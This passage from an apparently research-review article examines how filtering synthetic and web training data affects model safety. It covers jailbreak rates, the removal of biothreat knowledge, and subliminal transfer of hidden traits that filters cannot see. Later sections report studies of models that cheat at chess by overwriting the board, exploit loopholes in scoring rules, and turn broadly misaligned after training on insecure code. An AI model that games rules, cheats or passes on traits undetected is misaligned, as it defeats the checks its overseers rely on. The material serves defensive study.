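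Some of the unsafe outputs depend on the text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers the image generator can use. Its developers trained it on other data, so it may represent "bloody" or "naked" well even if the image generator has never trained on a flagged picture. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, lowered the rate of unsafe outputs to 9.6%. But removing the direction in the original encoder's output that seemed to represent unsafe content didn't lower the rate, which went from 15.6% to 16.8% in that test.

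They conclude that much of the remaining problem comes from the image generator's ability to combine harmless concepts. A model that has learned to draw people, kitchen knives and red liquid from harmless pictures can combine them into a stabbing scene when prompted. No filter that judges images one at a time can prevent this without removing the pictures of people or knives.

Fine-tuning can also undo part of the benefit of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe. The unsafe rate of the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, a bigger increase than for any other model trained on the full-sized dataset. It was still safer than the model trained on 9.6% unsafe images, but the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. One possible reason is that fine-tuning made all the images more realistic, including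 the unsafe ones.

### What the filter contributed in Safety Pretraining

The most useful experiment on text is in *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). They pre-trained 1.7-billion-parameter language models, mostly on web pages, and lowered the rate of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. The intermediate steps give less support for filtering than this overall drop suggests.

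The researchers had two classifiers score each page from 0 (safe) to 5 and used the higher score. They then trained a series of models, adding one change at a time. Every model received the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, followed by fine-tuning on maths problems. They included the maths step because fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety training. Nearly all attacks failed on every model before this step, and differences between the models appeared only afterwards.

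| Pre-training data | Successful attacks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unfiltered | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewritten pages that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| The same, plus refusals based on pages that had scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| The same, plus texts on moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| The same, plus tags on harmful text | about 8% | about −12 |

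Filtering alone made the model easier to attack. All the improvements came from what the researchers added, which was mostly synthetic data. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a web page showing a postcard of a lynching as a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For the worst pages, a model wrote dialogues in which an assistant declines a related request and says why. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures rewriting and refusals each contributed more.

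The tags in the last row are markers that the researchers scattered through harmful passages, so the safest model was trained on harmful text with warnings attached. The tags can also be used when generating text. At each step, the program checks how likely each possible continuation is to lead to a tag and drops the half most likely to do so. Adding tags only during the later instruction tuning worked much less well, with about 30% of attacks succeeding.

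Maini and colleagues think the filtered model did badly because it had never seen unsafe material and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. That may be right, but the model may instead have done badly because its data was less varied. The filter was very strict, keeping only pages that scored 0, and this removes a lot of ordinary text about war, crime and medicine. Removing the same amount of harmless text at random from another model's data would help to separate the two explanations. Deleting only pages that scored 4 or 5 might have worked better.

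Deletion helped little in the smaller post-training experiments in *Follow the Gradient* and *GR-SAP*, which fits this pattern. In *GR-SAP*, replacing Llama 3's unsafe answers with refusals worked far better than deletion.

### Clean data doesn't teach a model to refuse

A model trained on data with very little harmful text can still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Llama Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the *Magpie* pairs. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 of those pairs. The resulting model followed ordinary instructions about as well as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own assistant built on the same base model. Against GPT-4 Turbo, it won 22.7% of comparisons after a correction for length, and Meta's won 22.9%. But it reportedly refused about 80% of jailbreaks, compared with 93% for Meta's.

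This comparison isn't controlled, and either of two differences in training could account for some of the gap. Meta used more than 10 million examples, over 30 times as many as the *Magpie* model was trained on. Meta also used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, while the *Magpie* model learned only by imitation.

Still, a shortage of refusals is a likely cause. *Magpie*'s generator wrote mostly harmless questions, which rarely called for a refusal, so the student model had few refusals to imitate. A stricter safety filter wouldn't have added any. A developer could easily test this by adding a few thousand harmful requests with good refusals to the same 300,000 pairs and training the model again.

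### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked better when the aim is to keep a model from learning particular facts. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, with and without documents related to biological weapons. It then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about subjects such as virus genetics. The questions are harmless, but knowing the answers suggests that a model has learned related dangerous material. The test excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

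| Model | Biothreat questions (chance is 25%) | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Filtered | 33.9% | 44.7% |

On biothreat questions, the filtered model's advantage over guessing was about half the unfiltered model's. On a harder version of the test, where models couldn't compare the answer options, filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered model scored a point lower than the unfiltered one on general knowledge and slightly higher on reading comprehension.

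For the filtered model in the table, a small classifier was used during the last 50 billion tokens of training to keep documents that a word list had flagged by mistake. Another model was trained without the classifier, so every flagged document was removed, nearly twice as many in that stage. That model scored 34.7% on the biothreat questions, so the extra deletions brought no benefit.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, which usually removes safeguards added after pre-training within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biology papers. An attacker could train for longer but would need suitable text, and the researchers point out that the set of biology documents and questions they used cost its makers over $200,000 to build.

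Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When researchers included the relevant paper's abstract there, the filtered models answered well. The researchers also tried adding synthetic documents full of false biology to confuse the model further. This didn't help, and it often raised scores on biothreat questions, possibly because the documents made the model more familiar with the vocabulary.

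The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, before releasing it for anyone to download. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version still solved 81%, though its failure rate doubled.

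The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so we can't tell from the two scores what effect the cuts had. The description also suggests that the cuts affected only post-training and left whatever K3 had already learned. Hacking is also harder to isolate than virology. A model that gets better at finding and fixing bugs in ordinary code will usually get better at exploiting them, and no developer of a coding model would remove ordinary code from the training data.

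### The case for keeping some toxic text

The *Safety Pretraining* result suggests that a model may need to see harmful text to handle it well. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4, the filtered web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% while keeping the amount of C4 the same.

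As expected, training on more 4chan data made the raw models more toxic, at least up to a share of 20%. But it also made them better at recognising toxic statements about minorities and disabled people. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, Longpre and colleagues similarly found that filtering toxic pages out of pre-training data made models worse at identifying toxicity. It also made them worse at answering questions in most subjects.

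Li and colleagues explain the improvement with an idea about how models store concepts. A model represents each concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and changing one concept disturbs others. For a concept i with direction v_i, a vector of length 1, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

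E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

If a model's representations of toxicity and medicine have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medicine. An overlap of -0.8 would push it towards medicine instead. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a toy model that had to fit 12 concepts into four dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled with others, and adding examples reduced the entanglement. A corpus with hardly any toxic text might therefore produce a model whose representation of toxicity is entangled with other concepts.

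If so, toxicity should be easier to remove from a model trained on more of it. Li and colleagues tried several removal methods, including steering, which finds the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and shifts them the opposite way as the model generates text. They then used Perspective API to score the outputs for toxicity from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan |
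|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan data starts out more toxic than the C4 model but ends up less toxic under every treatment. Strong steering makes it worse at predicting text in general, but with weak steering it is still less toxic than the strongly steered C4 model and predicts ordinary text better. For most methods, the benefit peaked at around 10% or 15% 4chan data and then shrank.

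Heavy filtering also disadvantages some groups more than others. C4's word list disproportionately removed text in minority dialects, and even the best guard model in the Arabic tests produced many false positives for hate and sexual content. A student model trained on less text by and about minorities may write worse in their dialects and be less accurate about their lives. It may also be worse at detecting abuse aimed at them, which is the harm the filter was meant to reduce.

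If a filter deletes 1% of a dataset and that 1% contains most of a small community's writing, general benchmarks won't reveal the loss, because average scores in maths and general knowledge will barely change. Synthetic data may make the problem worse, since a pipeline that replaces deleted examples will do so in whatever style the generator tends to produce.

### How strong the case is

Li and colleagues found a large advantage for steering, but some of the other evidence is weaker. Because they kept the amount of C4 constant, the models with 4chan also trained on more text in total. Training another model on C4 plus the same number of harmless forum posts would have shown how much of the improvement came from toxicity and how much from extra, more varied text. In jailbreak tests on steered models, attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the one with 4chan, but with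 only 200 attacks on each, this difference could easily be chance.

Another, more practical objection is that the benefit depends on steering, which a person who downloads an open model can leave out. They would then have the model that scored 49.5 instead of the one that scored 41.4. A company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't have this problem.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the results conflict because filtering works for knowledge but fails for what it calls propensities, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A precise fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them can't work it out. Rudeness takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. The paper tested this explanation by attacking two models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to corrupt by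 fine-tuning, and it was considerably easier to corrupt with a prompt containing examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests.

The researchers present this as speculation, and both models were small. But it fits the image results, where filtering had a clear effect on nudity and almost none on hate. It also implies that developers should filter weapons instructions more strictly than insults, even if insults are far more common.

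For synthetic data, the stage of training probably matters as much as the type of harm. Li and colleagues added toxic text to pre-training, where a model learns what kinds of text exist. Most synthetic conversations are used in post-training, where the student learns how it should answer. A harmful reply gives the student an example to copy, and their experiment provides no evidence that leaving it in would help. But the student needs harmful requests to learn what to refuse. A developer can keep toxic text in requests, quotations and labelled examples while removing it wherever the assistant produces it.

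This doesn't help with lost text by and about minorities, because much of that text was never toxic. Developers can find these false alarms before deleting anything by having people read a sample from any dialect or group that the filter flags unusually often. If the filter is wrong about a group, restoring the original examples is better than generating new ones, unless the developer has checked that the generator can write convincingly in that dialect.

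## What harm can pass a filter that reads content correctly?

Removing visibly toxic text can make a student model safer in some respects, but a safety classifier judges only what a text means. A student also learns from details unrelated to meaning, such as which of several equally harmless words the generator tends to choose. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes can therefore keep data that changes a student for the worse. Researchers have found this with number sequences from a model with a hidden trait, ordinary exercises that weaken a model's refusals, and narrowly flawed material such as insecure code.

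### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, the fine-tuned copy chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the first model wrote code or worked through maths problems.

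They also fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned, meaning that it gave harmful or hostile answers on many subjects. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still picked up the misalignment.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give figures for text closer to real training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and had it answer varied harmless prompts. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove answers that looked misaligned, applying a stricter standard than in the final test.

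| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7% |
| Misaligned teachers | 83.3% |
| Students trained on the teachers' filtered answers | 57.6% |
| Students trained on the teachers' answers to maths problems | 25.6% |

Some of the 57.6% could come from subtly bad answers that Gemini missed. Maths answers leave much less room for bad advice, yet students trained on them still gave misaligned answers nearly four times as often as the original model. The maths training itself may have caused some of that increase, since it can weaken a model's safety whoever writes the answers.

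The teacher can make the student misaligned without writing the text. In another version, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored how likely each token was, and misalignment reached 67.2%. When Askin and colleagues repeated this with a different model and had Gemini delete misaligned answers before the student trained on them, the student became just as misaligned as without the filter.

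More complicated habits can also pass from teacher to student through number sequences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. A version of the French experiment that used only text took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, so a developer who trains on plain text is probably less exposed.

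### Faithful paraphrases

Far more developers train on web text that a model has rephrased than on lists of random numbers. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through paraphrases that keep the original meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed words associated with the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher.

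A repeat of the experiment for dolphins and eagles used sentences that insulted the animal. The dolphin-loving teacher, for example, had to reword the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies.

| Teacher's favourite animal | Gain from unrelated sentences | Gain from insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | not tested |
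| Elephant | 2.6 points | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | not tested |

The insults made almost no difference. The teacher models might have softened them, but when the researchers read the paraphrases that another model had flagged as suspicious, they found only seven softened or reversed sentences about dolphins, or 0.3% of the sample. The effect was small or uncertain for three of the five animals. Nobody has shown in this strict setting that a dangerous trait would pass as easily as a fondness for dolphins.

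### How numbers can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a steering vector, the same kind of direction in a model's activations that Li and colleagues used to reduce toxicity. They measured the teacher's vector as the average change that the system prompt causes:

v = average over prompts x of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

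Here h is the model's activations. Removing this vector from a teacher prompted to love cats while it wrote numbers left its students with almost no preference for cats. Replacing the system prompt with the vector did give students the preference. Fine-tuning on the numbers gave the student a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the effect.

The vector for loving cats also makes small, model-specific changes to the numbers a model picks. A copy of the model can imitate these changes by learning the vector, which also makes it prefer cats. A different model represents cats differently, so it learns little from the same numbers. This account also predicts which traits will pass. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make Qwen 2.5 prefer those animals, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

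Blank and colleagues acknowledge that one vector doesn't explain everything. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that no prompt could produce. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated word lists and answers learned part of this skill. On ordinary test inputs, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, about the same as the best steering vector they could find (39%). On inputs outside the training range, the student explained 29% and the vector only 11%.

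In some models, a large part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The differences in frequency can be tiny. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving model's sequences from neutral ones scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5. A safety classifier that reads one example at a time has nothing to flag, because the signal is a slight difference in frequency across thousands of examples.

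### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each of the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r)BA

W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are two thin matrices, and α controls the size of the correction. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

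In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. They concluded that it is a fragile side effect of LoRA settings, but they couldn't explain the strong results that Cloud and colleagues got through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't disclose its method.

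Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this comparison used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters.

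LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning much easier but isn't necessary for it. Full fine-tuning offers some protection when the dataset is small, but many synthetic datasets contain a million examples or more.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only when the test resembles the training, and this finding has held up better. Under Qwen's default system prompt, they trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9% with an empty one, not much more than the original model's 8.9%.

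### Ten generations and other base models

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through three chains of models. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen 2.5 trained only on numbers from the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. The untrained model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. With the system prompt removed, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every test prompt. The researchers chose two of the three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the number filter, so the preference might fade faster in a typical chain.

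Every model in those chains had the same base. Cloud and colleagues had found that the owl preference didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested that a shared base was necessary. Tang and colleagues have since found that preferences can pass between models with different bases, but the effect is usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student did, with a median gain of 35.3 points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

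Sharing a base model mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. In that setup, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of their models were very small, so the figures may not hold for commercial models.

Traits can also pass between model families through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work on "phantom transfer", in which a teacher model that favors, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and a judge model given a description of that preference removes suspicious answers. Later researchers found that the remaining text still contained subtle signs of the preference, which people and language models could often spot. Phantom transfer is therefore at least partly a filtering error, and a better classifier might catch more of it if the developer knew which preference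 to look for.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

The data can also cause harm when the model that generated it has no hidden trait. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched ordinary instruction data for examples that a chat model processes in much the same way as harmful ones. Fine-tuning on 100 of these examples made the model comply with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions.

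Maini and colleagues also weakened their models' safety by fine-tuning them on maths problems. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that benign examples damage safety training less than explicitly harmful ones. But a developer can filter out the harmful examples, whereas removing every list and maths problem would ruin the dataset. It makes more sense to keep them and add harmful requests paired with good refusals, as *GR-SAP* did.

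### Narrow flaws with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code didn't have this effect. The harm seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant, which a classifier can't judge from the code alone.

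Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice has similar effects. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers in 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical tutoring or financial summaries. The misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was also likely to give bad financial advice. Training examples don't have to be harmful to cause misalignment. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* describes earlier work in which models learned to exploit loopholes in scoring rules on low-stakes tasks. The researchers had filtered out harmful responses, but the models still became misaligned in other ways.

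The hazard taxonomies described earlier would catch little of this data.

| Data | Hazard categories that might catch it |
|---|---|
| Number sequences and faithful paraphrases | none |
| Maths problems and ordinary lists | none |
| Code with security holes | probably none, since "malware" usually means code written to do harm |
| Bad medical or financial advice | specialised advice, misconceptions or risky financial practices, depending on the taxonomy |
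| Answers that exploit a scoring rule | none |

These entries follow from the category definitions, not from tests of actual classifiers. Even the specialised advice category is a poor fit, because neither AILuminate's rule nor Llama Guard 4's depends on whether the advice is correct. Scanning code for security flaws and fact-checking advice would work better than any hazard category. No content policy would help with number sequences or faithful paraphrases.

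### Checking the models as well as the data

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote each piece of data. If a generator later turns out to be flawed, the developer can find and remove everything it wrote. The record should include the system prompt, because in many of these experiments it was the only source of the trait. A generator prompted to write as a bitter man might pass on some of his bitterness even in conversations that a filter classifies as harmless, though nobody seems to have tested this with realistic personas. The record should also cover the models that wrote the generator's own training data, since a trait can survive for ten generations.

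Gisler and colleagues also suggest testing the generator directly for bad traits. This is sensible because Askin and colleagues found that the teacher largely determines where the student becomes misaligned, while the data affects how much. But a test can miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions. For example, the teacher that switched to French for women's names would look normal in a test without names. The strength of a trait in the teacher also doesn't reliably predict how much of it the student will acquire. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar preferences passed on very different amounts, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference.

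Using a generator with a different base model from the student's is a simple precaution, and it greatly reduces the effect for number sequences. Many pipelines use the same base model for both, as Xu and colleagues did when they trained a Llama 3 model on *Magpie*. Changing the generator's family does not prevent harm from insecure code or from maths problems that weaken refusals.

Testing the student covers all these problems, whatever their cause, but the results depend heavily on the questions. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of comparisons. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, some student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's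 animal in everyday answers. A good test would therefore include open-ended questions, use the system prompt from training as well as others, and compare the student with one trained on data from a neutral generator.

Changing the training method may help, but the evidence conflicts. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that penalising the student's drift from the original model early in training greatly reduced the transfer of traits, and more consistently than paraphrasing the data. Feng and colleagues found that several common penalties increased transfer. They used different penalties and reported the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so both results could be right. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that finding and deleting the responsible examples hasn't worked dependably either.

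Most defences also require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to find an unknown one. They have the same teacher write several datasets for different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and record how the weights change. The skills that the copies learn vary from task to task, but the teacher's trait should change the weights in much the same way every time. The estimated direction of the trait is

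û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions on which the datasets disagree. The developer can then exaggerate the remaining direction in a model and see what it starts talking about, or remove that direction from the student. In tests with animal preferences, this revealed the animal, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. The calculation always produces some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to decide whether the exaggerated model is showing a bad trait or just an ordinary skill.
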